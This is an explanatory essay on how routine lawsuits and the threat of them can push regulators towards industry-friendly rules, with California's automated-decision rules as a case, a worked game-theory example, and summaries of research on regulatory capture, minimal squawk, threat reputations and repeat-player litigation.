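# Routine litigation as a route to regulatory capture, and what it could mean for AI oversight

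## What is regulatory capture, and how could lawsuits produce it?

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on decision-makers leads to policy that departs from the public interest. Accounts of it usually focus on lobbying, campaign money and the movement of staff between agencies and the firms they oversee. Lawsuits are a less studied route. A company with a large legal budget can challenge nearly every important decision a regulator makes, and over time the regulator may begin to write its decisions with the next lawsuit in mind.

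On 4 April 2025 the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator, argued about this problem in public. The agency had been working since 2023 on rules for automated decision-making technology, which is software that makes or helps make decisions about people. A board member, Alastair Mactaggart, warned his colleagues that if they passed the draft “we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties”, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. The same day, the board narrowed key definitions in the draft and dropped requirements that would have restricted the use of personal data for targeted advertising and for training AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Another member, Jennifer Urban, objected that the conversation itself invited people to sue, whether or not their claims had merit,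 and that litigation risk was not her standard.

Fear of lawsuits was only one of the pressures on the agency. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway* (2025) reports that business groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom had all complained that the rules would cost businesses money, might stifle innovation and would usurp the legislature's authority. Whether the agency's retreat counts as capture depends partly on the facts and partly on the definition, because scholars have used the word in two different senses.

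### What "capture" means

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit, typically by getting the state to keep competitors out. This kind of capture tends to make rules stricter, because established firms want licences and standards that newcomers cannot meet. Much writing on AI still uses the word in this sense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), for example, raises the concern that large platforms call for regulation and then shape the statutes to entrench themselves.

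A firm that sues its regulator usually wants a weaker rule, a delayed one, or none. Later scholars widened the term "capture" to include such aims. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry by its own intent and action repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.

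Carpenter and Moss also set a strict standard of evidence. Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They object to Stigler's recommendation to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Following the economist Roger Noll, they argue that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

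Few allegations get that far. A favourite exhibit in the older literature is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. The commission that supervised the railroads, Olney wrote, would come round to the railroads' view of things as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by an interested observer and tells us nothing direct about how the commission then behaved. (Mactaggart's warning has the same limitation. It is good evidence of what one board member expected.)

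Capture can also be weak or strong. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. They call it strong when the public would do better if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. If lawsuits do produce capture, it is probably mostly the weak kind, since narrowing a rule leaves part of it in place. The Californian board's final package kept mandatory cybersecurity audits and privacy assessments, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025).

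### Where litigation appears in studies of AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to apply the wider sense to AI. It defines capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through an identifiable mechanism. Under this definition, a bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is a company's successful lobbying for a policy that serves the public.

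The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024 to find out which mechanisms were at work. Most of the experts worked in American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups; two were a current and a former congressional staffer, and four worked in European or British civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve, which industry actors took part in policy and what those actors wanted. They then showed the expert a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most at the time and what was missing. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

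Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers talk about and how they frame it, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, industry influence over academics in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Lawsuits fall under what the researchers call procedural obstruction, in which industry actors intentionally impede a policymaker or regulator by interfering with procedure. Their examples are repeatedly stalling a standards committee, filing multiple lawsuits against an agency to prevent enforcement, and repeatedly requesting reconsideration. Only one interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, and that person had standards bodies in mind, not courts.

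The table also has a column for possible mitigations. Against the revolving door, for instance, Wei and colleagues suggest better ethics enforcement and higher pay for regulators. Against procedural obstruction they offer nothing except a note that the question needs more research. (Cultural capture, which works through shared background and social ties, gets the same note.)

The researchers put cases where a regulator holds back because it *expects* a lawsuit in a separate category, private threats. One of their examples is a regulator that declines to investigate a company because it believes the company would sue. This is the mechanism closest to the scene in California, but the researchers judged private threats less relevant to the United States and left them out of the discussion. No interviewee suggested that AI companies were using them.

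I think one shouldn't read much into the interviewees' silence, given the date.

When the interviews took place, no authority in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so companies had hardly anything to sue over. Wei and colleagues expect that influence may change as rules come into force. They decline to claim that anyone has captured American AI policy, and most of their interviewees thought nobody had.

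Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a longer list in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, with 27 mechanisms in five categories ranging from direct influence on policy to influence over public discourse. They applied it to 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Litigation by companies is not among the 27 mechanisms. Lawsuits appear in the paper only as a tactic that civil society groups might use against companies.

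The nearest entry is "misinterpret laws", which covers contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. It fits this question poorly. A company that argues for a contestable reading of a statute may well be wrong, but that is for the courts to decide, and the coding scheme has no way to distinguish a misreading from a sound argument that no judge has yet heard.

The omission is only weak evidence that litigation does not matter. Three quarters of the articles were Reuters stories published around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and a regulator that quietly drops an idea for fear of a lawsuit seldom makes the news. The coding also required judgement. Before they conferred, the two annotators of each article chose identical mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

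### How a regulator decides, and how a firm challenges the decision

A regulator normally drafts a decision, consults on it and finalises it. A firm may then challenge the decision, and if the challenge succeeds, a court or tribunal orders a remedy.

California's rules show the early stages. The agency invited comments on a first version in 2023 and revised the text several times, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A later comment period and a public hearing brought in more than 1,664 pages of written comments. After the meeting of 4 April, the staff produced a narrower text, whose definition covered only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making and left out tools that merely help a person decide, according to the National Law Review. The board opened a second consultation on this version, which closed on 2 June, as IAPP reported, and unanimously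 adopted the final rules on 24 July.

Federal agencies in the United States follow a similar process, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and answers them when it issues the final rule. Comments inform the agency, but firms can also use them to prepare for a lawsuit. American courts generally judge a rule on the record the agency had before it, so a firm that means to sue has good reason to put its objections and evidence into that record early.

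Challenges come in two main forms. In *judicial review*, a court checks whether the regulator acted within its powers, reasoned adequately and followed the proper procedure, but does not remake the decision. In *merits review*, a tribunal can find the regulator's decision wrong and replace it or order a new one. Suppose a regulator allows a company a 5% return on its investment. A court on judicial review asks whether the regulator considered the evidence and explained the figure, while a tribunal on merits review can ask whether 5% is right. The *standard of review* is the test that determines how closely the court or tribunal examines the decision.

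If the challenger wins, the usual remedy in American federal courts is *vacatur*, an order that sets the rule aside. The agency must then start again if it still wants the rule. Sometimes a court instead sends the rule back to the agency for a better explanation and leaves it in force meanwhile. A challenger can also ask at the outset for a *preliminary injunction*, which blocks enforcement while the court decides the case. For a rule about fast-moving technology, this can matter as much as the final judgment. Federal judges deciding whether to grant one weigh how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, how the hardships to each side compare, and where the public interest lies.

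None of these procedures was created to help industry capture regulators, and some of their supporters wanted to prevent capture. The book chapter *Courts and Regulatory Capture* describes federal courts, like Congress and the president, as supervisors that can nudge a straying agency back on course. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the default procedure for federal agencies, was meant to reassure businesses and lawyers alarmed by the New Deal. But according to the Niskanen Center, liberal lawyers in the 1960s and 1970s came to see intensive judicial review as a way to stop agencies from giving powerful interests special favours.

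The same right to sue can also help a firm capture its regulator. A firm may win a weak case because it out-argues an agency with few lawyers. It may lose but still delay the rule for years and take up staff time that the agency needed elsewhere. Or it may never sue, because the regulator scales back the decision beforehand. An *anticipatory effect* is a change that a regulator makes because it expects a challenge, whether or not one follows. Economists have formal models of the threats behind such changes. The effect should be most common where firms bring *routine challenges*, meaning that they contest most important decisions or everyone expects them to.

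### Telling capture from accountability

A regulator that changes course under legal pressure may be giving in, or it may be obeying the law. Three tests, adapted from the evidence that Carpenter and Moss demand, help to separate the two:

- Did the outcome move away from the public interest?
- Did the firm's capacity to litigate move it more than the legal merit of its case did?
- Does the effect persist across decisions?

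The outcome test needs a measure of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, where challenged, the courts have upheld. By this measure, a firm that wins because the regulator broke the statute has moved policy *towards* the public interest, however much money it makes from the victory. Suspicion of capture then falls mainly on settlements, retreats and delays, where no court has ruled on the point. The measure is imperfect, since statutes are often vague and judges make mistakes, but it gives people something definite to argue about.

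The capacity test is whether a poorer firm with the same legal argument would have obtained the same change. The persistence test follows from the words "consistently or repeatedly" in Carpenter and Moss's definition. Any regulator will sometimes compromise or misjudge a case, so a single concession is weak evidence of capture.

Two invented disputes are clearer examples than most real ones. In the first, an energy regulator sets a price control, which limits the revenue a monopoly may collect from customers over a fixed period, here five years. The company's network is worth £2 billion, and the regulator allows it a 5% return.

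In one version, the company's appeal holds the regulator accountable. The regulator accidentally leaves equipment worth £100 million out of its calculation, the company appeals, and the tribunal corrects the error. Customers pay £5 million a year more, or £25 million over the period. If the statute entitles an efficient company to a return on its assets, the correction serves the statute's purpose. A small company with one lawyer and the same spreadsheet would have won too. The appeal doesn't affect the next price control, except perhaps by prompting more careful checking.

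The other version meets all three tests for capture. The calculation is sound, and the regulator's own lawyers expect the 5% to survive an appeal. But the company appealed against the last two price controls and has already hired counsel for a third appeal, so the regulator settles on 5.5%. No new evidence supports the increase, which costs customers £10 million a year, or £50 million in all. A neighbouring company with the same risks and no record of appeals gets 5%. At the next review, the staff take 5.5% as their starting point for the company that appeals.

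Customers pay more and the company gains in both versions, so we cannot distinguish the two by looking for who benefits, as Stigler recommended.

California's retreat falls somewhere in between. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) holds that the agency removed provisions that would have better protected the public, and blames intense lobbying. The governor and business groups thought the earlier draft was the harmful one. Mactaggart argued that the draft exceeded the agency's authority over privacy by constraining AI. If he was right, the cuts corrected an overreach, but no court had ruled on the final text when the board made them. The cuts survived from April to July, but they involve only one set of rules. The record supports the modest claim that the expectation of lawsuits was one of several pressures, all in the same direction.

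Industry can capture a regulator, a legislature or an attorney general, but the evidence needed to show capture differs for each. A regulator works under a mandate that a legislature has written, so one can compare its retreat with that mandate. A legislature that repeals or narrows a law because a company has sued, or might sue, changes the standard itself, and it answers to voters for doing so. An attorney general who postpones enforcement or settles a case leaves the statute unchanged but changes what firms face in practice.

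The distinction matters in practice for American AI policy because the country has no federal regulatory framework for the use of AI, as *Visible to the Court* (2026) observes, and states make many of the decisions. Colorado's AI Act, for example, relies on the state's attorney general for enforcement. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) already advises legislators to choose policies that courts will uphold and that carry a low risk of litigation. A legislature respects the constitution when it avoids laws that courts would strike down, but if it also avoids lawful policies because a company is sure to sue over them, it gives the most litigious companies a say over what it enacts.

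## How can the threat of a challenge change a decision before anyone sues?

A regulator that expects a lawsuit has to weigh what a strict rule would achieve against the risk that a court will strike it down and the trouble of defending it. The firm, in turn, weighs whether suing would be worthwhile. If each side can roughly predict what the other will do, the regulator may choose a rule just weak enough to keep the firm from suing. An invented numerical example shows how this happens and how much it can weaken a rule.

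### A worked example

Suppose a regulator chooses how strict to make a rule, on a scale *s* from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest version anyone has proposed). The rule brings the public a benefit of 100*s* − 50*s*², in millions of pounds, which rises more and more slowly with strictness and reaches 50 at *s* = 1. Compliance costs the firm 80*s*. If the firm sues, the court voids the whole rule with probability 0.4*s*, so it is more likely to void a stricter rule.

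A win saves the firm 80*s*, and the firm wins with probability 0.4*s*, so a suit is worth 0.4*s* × 80*s* = 32*s*² on average. The firm sues when that exceeds its legal cost. Doubling the rule's strictness, *s*, makes a suit four times as valuable, because a stricter rule costs more to obey and is also easier to beat. With a legal cost of 8, the firm breaks even at *s* = 0.5 and sues over anything stricter.

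The regulator can therefore stop at 0.5, where nobody sues and the rule is worth 37.5, or go further and defend the rule in court. A contested rule survives with probability 1 − 0.4*s*, so its expected benefit is (1 − 0.4*s*)(100*s* − 50*s*²). This peaks at *s* of about 0.74, where the rule survives roughly 71 times in 100 and is worth 32.8 on average. A lawsuit also burdens the regulator with staff time, outside lawyers and embarrassment. If that burden is 20, the best contested rule is worth only 12.8, and the regulator chooses 0.5.

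The firm's compliance bill falls from 80 to 40 without it paying to go to court, while the public forgoes 12.5, a quarter of the benefit on offer. Because no one files a case, anyone counting lawsuits would see no sign of conflict between the two sides.

Now give the firm a legal cost of 2, perhaps because it already employs a large legal department. It will sue over anything stricter than 0.25. A rule at that level is worth 21.9, which still beats 12.8, so the regulator retreats again. The merits have not changed at all: at any given strictness, the court is exactly as likely to void the rule as before. The rule is half as strict only because this firm can sue more cheaply, which is what the capacity test for capture looks for. (Real firms differ in more than the price of a lawsuit, because money can also buy a better chance of winning.)

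The regulator's own cost of a lawsuit matters just as much. If a lawsuit cost it nothing, the regulator would compare 32.8 with 21.9, set the rule at 0.74 and fight. It backs down once a lawsuit costs it about 11. The firm can expect to pay about 44 in compliance costs and legal fees if the regulator fights, against 20 if it backs down, so this firm gains more from the threat of a lawsuit than from the lawsuit itself.

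| Firm's legal cost | Cost of a lawsuit to the regulator | Strictness chosen | Expected public benefit, less the regulator's cost | Does the firm sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 or more | any | 1 | 50 | no |
| 8 | 20 | 0.5 | 37.5 | no |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 37.5 | no |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 21.9 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 32.8 | yes |

The third row shows that a regulator doesn't have to be timid to change its decision in anticipation of a challenge. Even one that loses nothing by going to court concedes something to the firm with a legal cost of 8, because a certain 37.5 is better than a gamble with an expected value of 32.8.

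The example also assumes that the benefit formula measures the public's entire interest. If the firm's compliance costs counted in full as a loss to the public, the net benefit would be 20*s* − 50*s*². The best rule would then be *s* = 0.2, and every retreat in the table would be an improvement.

### When the firm has a point

So far, 0.4*s* has been the chance that the court voids a lawful rule. Suppose instead that it is the chance that the rule exceeds the regulator's powers. If we follow Carpenter's suggestion and measure the public interest by the statute, the benefits of an unlawful rule don't count, whether or not anyone sues.

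On that reading, the regulator should have wanted *s* = 0.74 from the start, rather than *s* = 1, because beyond 0.74 the growing risk of illegality outweighs the extra benefit. The rule at 0.74 is worth 32.8. The firm with a legal cost of 8 still pushes the rule down to 0.5, which is worth 30, so the public loses only 2.8. The firm with a legal cost of 2 pushes it to 0.25, which is worth 19.7, so the public loses 13.1. Respect for the law can justify only the move from 1 to 0.74.

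The regulator can repair some defects that have nothing to do with strictness, such as a skipped consultation or an unexplained figure. Suppose careful work cuts the chance of losing from 0.4*s* to 0.1*s*. A suit is then worth 8*s*², which never exceeds 8, so the firm with a legal cost of 8 never sues. The regulator can therefore adopt the full rule, which is worth 45 after allowing for the 10% chance that it is still unlawful. Against the firm with a legal cost of 2, the regulator can double the strictness from 0.25 to 0.5. In both cases fear of a lawsuit has led to a sounder, stricter rule, which is roughly what supporters of judicial review hope for.

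But repairing a decision takes time and good lawyers, and a regulator short of both may find it easier to back down. Field studies are needed to find out how often real agencies do each.

### Why a regulator might dread a challenge

The result in the example depended heavily on the figure of 20 for the regulator's cost. Legal fees and staff time account for some of it, but a challenge can also damage the reputation of the people who made the decision. In 1972, George Hilton argued that regulators pacify firms because they hope for jobs in the industry, and he coined the phrase "minimal squawk" for this behaviour. The Oxford economist Clare Leaver later developed a formal model of it in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009). Since laws had largely closed off the jobs Hilton had in mind, she looked at reputation more broadly. The regulators in her model are public-spirited and take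 no bribes, but they would rather not have their mistakes exposed.

In the model, a regulator must decide whether to be tough or generous with a firm whose true costs only the firm knows. She should be tough if the costs are low and generous if they are high. She can only estimate the costs imperfectly, though able regulators do so more accurately than less able ones. Each regulator knows which type she is, but her professional peers and possible future employers don't, and they judge her by what they see.

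Invented percentages make the logic easier to follow. Suppose able regulators read costs correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that peers start out thinking a regulator equally likely to be either. The firm lets it be known that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong and will keep quiet about generous ones. If every regulator simply follows her reading, then:

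- a tough decision that proves right raises the peers' estimate that she is able to 60%;
- a tough decision that proves wrong lowers it to 20%;
- a generous decision leaves it at 50%, because no one finds out whether it was right.

A less able regulator who thinks costs are low can expect an average estimate of 44% if she is tough (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), while generosity guarantees her 50%. An able regulator in the same position can expect 56% from toughness, so she has no reason to be generous instead. If the less able regulator cares enough about her standing, she will sometimes be generous even when she thinks she should be tough. She won't always be generous, because if only able regulators were ever tough, toughness would prove ability and the less able would want to copy it. In equilibrium, less able regulators mix the two, and the firm gets more generosity than the public should want.

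The bias towards generosity depends on peers learning only which tough decisions were wrong. If they also learned which generous decisions were wrong, the less able regulator could not hide her mistakes by being generous, and would follow her own reading of the case. Firms can usually organise to contest tough decisions, but customers, who would gain from challenges to generous ones, find it harder to organise because each has little at stake.

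In Leaver's model, the firm "squawks" through something like a press release rather than a lawsuit, but her main example resembles litigation. An American state utility commission that wants to cut an electricity company's rates has to open a formal review. The commission and the company file testimony, an administrative law judge hears the case, and the company can appeal. These proceedings reveal the company's costs and, through them, the quality of the commission's judgement. The commission can avoid this exposure by leaving rates alone.

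### What Leaver found in the utility commissions

To test the model, Leaver used commissioners' statutory terms of office as a measure of how much they worry about their reputations. Commissioners with shorter terms have more reason to worry, because they will soon need the good opinion of people outside the agency and have less time to enjoy the satisfaction of having decided well.

Leaver contrasts her account with a rival explanation, which she calls the capture hypothesis, that firms bribe regulators. A firm and a commissioner who deal with each other for years have time to build the trust that corruption needs, so under this hypothesis longer terms should make bribery easier and tough regulation less common. When costs are falling and a commission has grounds to cut rates, longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews if Leaver's account is right and fewer if the capture hypothesis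 is right.

Leaver's 2007 working paper, an earlier version of the article, describes the data in full. The data cover 99 investor-owned electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In the 24 states whose commissioners had terms of at least six years throughout, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 57% in 1982 to 25% in 1990. In five states that changed their terms, almost all to shorter ones, the share fell from 64% to 5%. The drop was 26 percentage points larger in these five states. With so few states, the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

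Regressions that control for other features of the firms, commissions and states give similar results. Moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the predicted chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where operating costs had fallen most, by about 6 points on average, and not at all where costs had risen most. The squawk model predicts this difference between falling and rising costs. The difference was not statistically significant in the simplest regressions that compared each utility only with itself over time, perhaps because so few states changed their terms.

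The yearbooks Leaver used did not consistently show who had asked for a review, which could have spoiled the test because companies also ask for reviews when they want higher rates. If longer terms merely encouraged companies to ask, customers should have paid more. Leaver instead found that each extra year of term went with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. She puts the saving at about $20 per household per year, but that looks too high because it is based on a home using about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, a figure more plausible for all the energy a household consumes.

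Experience is the most serious alternative explanation. Commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job, and they may open more reviews because they know how. Leaver replies that reviews dropped abruptly after states shortened terms, whereas a loss of experience should have reduced them gradually. She also found that the difference between periods of falling and rising costs became larger when she added a rough measure of a commission's experience. She concedes that a clean test would require following individual commissioners over time, which she could not do.

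Leaver concludes that the evidence is against the capture hypothesis, by which she means capture by bribery, though readers sometimes take this as evidence against capture in general. Carpenter and Moss use a wider definition, which includes a firm that deliberately and repeatedly uses the threat of criticism to get softer decisions. By that definition, her results are, if anything, modest evidence *for* capture, though of a kind that needs no corruption and probably no lawsuit.

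### How a firm shows that it will fight

The regulator in the worked example knew the firm's legal cost, but a real regulator has to guess. If it thinks a lawsuit would cost the firm 8 when the true figure is 2, it will set the rule at 0.5 and the firm will sue. A firm therefore has a reason to convince the regulator in advance that it is ready to sue, even if it isn't.

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies use campaign money and lobbying to show regulators that they are willing to contest an agency's specific decisions in the political arena. Simply saying so would not convince regulators, because every firm would claim to be ready for a fight. Spending is more convincing if only a firm that is really willing to fight would spend that much.

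Their formal model has an equilibrium with two testable features. Large political donors comply less with the rules than small donors do, but the agency monitors them less because it expects them to resist more. Firms whose problems are already publicly visible cut their political spending.

Gordon and Hafer tested these predictions by matching the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated American nuclear power plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They report strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the second.

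The second prediction has weaker support, but it helps distinguish signaling from a simpler theory, that donations buy protection from politicians, which could also explain why big donors see fewer inspectors. A company in visible trouble needs more protection, so it should spend more if that is what donations buy. If spending is a signal, the company should spend less, presumably because an agency that can already see a serious problem will inspect whatever the company does. Gordon and Hafer have a political fight in mind, so their results support the idea that displaying a willingness to fight can deter an agency, but they don't show that legal budgets work the same way.

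Later evidence from electric utilities suggests that firms are selective about when they seek political influence. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* examines American utilities' contributions to state politicians between 1999 and 2010. Firms gave more when they faced more opposition from other groups at regulatory hearings, and the increase was larger when the regulators were inexperienced or close to reappointment. Leaver's account suggests that these regulators would also worry most about their reputations, although the firms in this study were trying to win over the politicians who oversee the regulators.

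### Why a reputation for suing makes threats cheap

A firm can show most clearly that it will sue by filing a lawsuit, even one that loses money. Suppose a cautious regulator believes a lawsuit costs the firm 8 and sets the rule at 0.4 to leave a safety margin. A suit is then worth 5.1 to the firm on average and costs 8, so the firm would not gain from that suit alone. But if it sues anyway, and the regulator concludes that lawsuits must cost this firm only 2, the regulator sets the next rule at 0.25. The firm loses an average of 2.9 on the lawsuit but saves 12 on the next rule, and perhaps 12 more on each one after that.

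A firm in this position is a *repeat player*, a party that expects many disputes of the same kind and litigates each with the later ones in mind. A sensible regulator will suspect that the firm's threat to sue is a bluff. Finding out whether bluffing can still work requires a model in which the firm and the regulator both reason about it.

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) starts by assuming that threats are credible. In its model, the wish to be re-elected is enough to make a politician choose good policies until "nasty" interest groups appear that can harass her. After that, she chooses good policies only in some circumstances, however honest and able she is. Di Tella told ProMarket what prompted the work. Standard capture theory implies that regulation will be good if regulators are honest and refuse money, but he knew several such people in government who still could not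 deliver it. He counts lengthy litigation and media smears among the punishments, and said that reformers' own parties often left them to face the consequences alone.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why an official might believe the threat, even though punishing her after she refuses is costly and comes too late to change her decision. In the model, one pressure group deals with a series of officials, each of whom sees how the group treated her predecessors. The group may be tough and always punish a refusal, or it may be weak and prefer to avoid the expense. Officials can't tell which. A weak group may therefore punish early refusals so that later officials think it is tough.

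How long it keeps this up depends on how many officials are still to come. Write *n* for the number left, including the present one, *c* for what a punishment costs the group and *r* for the harm it does to the official. If every official is open to persuasion, a weak group punishes a refusal for certain as long as officials put the chance that it is tough at or above

*c* / [*r* (1 + *r*/*c*)^(*n*−2)], for *n* of 2 or more.

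In the paper's example, *c* is 1, *r* is 1.3 and there are ten officials. With two officials left, they must think it at least 77% likely that the group is tough. With five left, the threshold is about 6%, and with ten it is about 0.1%. So when many decisions lie ahead, even a very slight suspicion that a group is vindictive is enough to make a reluctant group behave vindictively.

Officials understand this, so they accept less in return for cooperating. In the same illustration, granting the favour hurts an official by 3, through her conscience or the risk of exposure, so she would normally want at least 3 in return. When the threat is fully credible, she accepts 1.7, because the punishment for refusing would hurt her by 1.3. If the punishment hurt her by more than 3, she would grant the favour for nothing, and the group could even demand payment from her. Nobody refuses in this illustration,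 so the group's reputation lets it threaten officials without having to punish any of them. A regulator who would never take a bribe can still give way if the punishment would hurt more than the concession.

The papers apply only partly to routine challenges to regulation. They use the phrase "legal harassment", but the leading example in *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) is the prosecution of Anwar Ibrahim, a former deputy prime minister of Malaysia, on charges that Amnesty International considered politically motivated. An ordinary company that appeals against a price control is acting lawfully and may be right. Its suit might also pay for itself, in which case the threat is credible without any reputation. Reputation matters for suits that would lose money on their own, which are also the most likely to be decided by the firm's capacity to litigate rather than by the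 merits.

Each official in the 2005 model also meets the group only once, but a regulatory agency lasts as long as the firms it supervises. It can build its own reputation by defending sound decisions even when settling would be cheaper. The theory doesn't limit the role of repeat player to industry. The 2005 paper is also theoretical, so it shows that a group could profit from a reputation for punishing refusals but doesn't measure how many groups do.

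The 2006 paper adds a slower effect. It assumes that people apply for public office if it offers at least what they could earn elsewhere, that abler people can earn more elsewhere, and that the state hires the ablest applicant. Threats make office less attractive, so the ablest candidates stay away. If the same holds for regulators, years of legal attack could leave an agency with less capable staff, and according to Leaver, they are also the most tempted to avoid a fight. The effect is probably stronger when officials face personal legal attack than when a court only reviews their agency's decisions.

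### Why win rates mislead

Court records can't settle how much influence firms gain by suing, because the cases that reach judgment are an unrepresentative sample of all disputes, as Priest and Klein (1984) pointed out in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Even if companies usually lose in court, their lawsuits may be more than a nuisance.

In the model, a trial costs more than a settlement, so two sides with a similar idea of who will win can save money by settling. They go to trial only when the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. Specifically, the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning must exceed the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the extra cost of a trial divided by the sum at stake. If a trial costs the two sides 20 more than a settlement, and 100 is at stake, the gap has to exceed 20 percentage points.

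A gap that large is most likely in close cases. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) illustrates this with two disputes in which the parties disagree about the facts by the same small amount. In the first, the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the legal borderline and gives itself a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts that chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. The second dispute is far from the borderline, so the same disagreement produces estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle. Because disputes like the second one settle, trials provide evidence mostly about close cases.

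Priest and Klein are best known for the bolder prediction that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee find that most other models of litigation don't support this prediction and that the empirical literature gives it only modest support. The evidence for the basic point about selection is much stronger. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* reports strong evidence for it in how win rates vary with trial rates across judges and types of case, and Chang found strongly suggestive support for the wider model in about half a million observations from Taiwan.

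Win rates still provide some evidence about the law. Klerman and Lee's earlier article, *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), argues that selection is only partial, so a change in the law still has a muted effect on the win rate. Priest and Klein had thought selection so strong that nobody could infer anything about the law from win rates.

With regulators, selection begins even earlier. Priest and Klein were concerned with disputes that the parties settle, but a regulator that weakens a rule in advance leaves no dispute to settle. In the worked example, the firm facing a regulator afraid of court gets a weaker rule and never appears in the court records. The records include only the firm facing a regulator willing to defend its rule in court, and that firm loses 71% of the time.

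Suppose two agencies each draft ten rules. The first fears lawsuits over seven of them and weakens all seven. Firms sue over the other three, which are legally solid, and lose. The second agency weakens nothing, faces lawsuits over all ten rules and loses four. The first agency has a perfect record in court, and the second has won only 60% of its cases. But firms changed seven of the first agency's rules without a judge hearing the arguments, and changed only four of the second's, all after a judge had heard them.

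A firm's own win rate is just as hard to interpret. Priest and Klein predicted that a plaintiff with more at stake than its opponent would win more than half of its trials, and Klerman and Lee say that tests have partly confirmed this. A company that sees each case as a precedent for many later ones may have more at stake in this way. But a company that sues to build a reputation will also bring weak cases, which it mostly loses. Both habits may increase a company's influence over the regulator, although they move its win rate in opposite directions.

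Better evidence comes from the decisions themselves. Researchers can compare a regulator's drafts with its final rules, or compare its treatment of similar firms that differ in how readily they sue. They can also count how often a regulator had grounds to act but left the firm alone, as Leaver did with the utility commissions.

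## How do money and expertise decide who gains from the right to challenge?

A right to challenge regulators can be open to everyone and still benefit some people far more than others. The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), traced the difference to how often a party goes to court. He contrasted "repeat players" with "one-shotters", who litigate once or rarely. An injured driver is a one-shotter, and the insurance company she sues is a repeat player.

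### Why repeat players do better

Some of the repeat player's advantages are economies of scale. It already employs specialists, keeps records it can use in later cases and knows the court's staff. A repeat player such as an insurer can also risk losing individual cases, because it only needs its approach to succeed over the whole series. Someone with everything at stake in one case may accept a poor settlement to avoid the worst outcome.

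The advantage that matters most for regulation is being able to choose which cases to fight. A settlement usually sets no precedent, so a repeat player can settle the cases it expects to lose and litigate those likely to produce a favourable rule. Galanter's example is Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under the Good Faith Act. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the judgment would guide later disputes. Manufacturers fought only when the facts didn't favour the dealer, and settled the other cases. Most dealers cared more about money than about precedent, so they took the settlements. The courts therefore heard a series of cases that suited the manufacturers, and the case law could come to favour them without any judge being biased.

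Galanter classes regulators as repeat players, like the firms they regulate. The United States government shows how a public body can benefit from this position. According to figures he cites from the 1960s and early 1970s, the Solicitor General, who handles the government's Supreme Court cases, approved appeals in only about a tenth of the cases that the government had lost and could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, barely more than the two thirds that appellants won in general. It had a much clearer advantage when the other side appealed, winning 56% of those cases, compared with about a third for a typical party in that position.

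Galanter expected that two repeat players would settle most disputes informally if they needed each other. He made an exception for governments and monopolies, because neither side can end the relationship, just as a water company can't choose another regulator. He thought such parties would go to court now and then to show their strength and make their threats credible, much as in the reputation models described earlier. The one-shotters in these disputes are mostly people who aren't in court, such as household customers.

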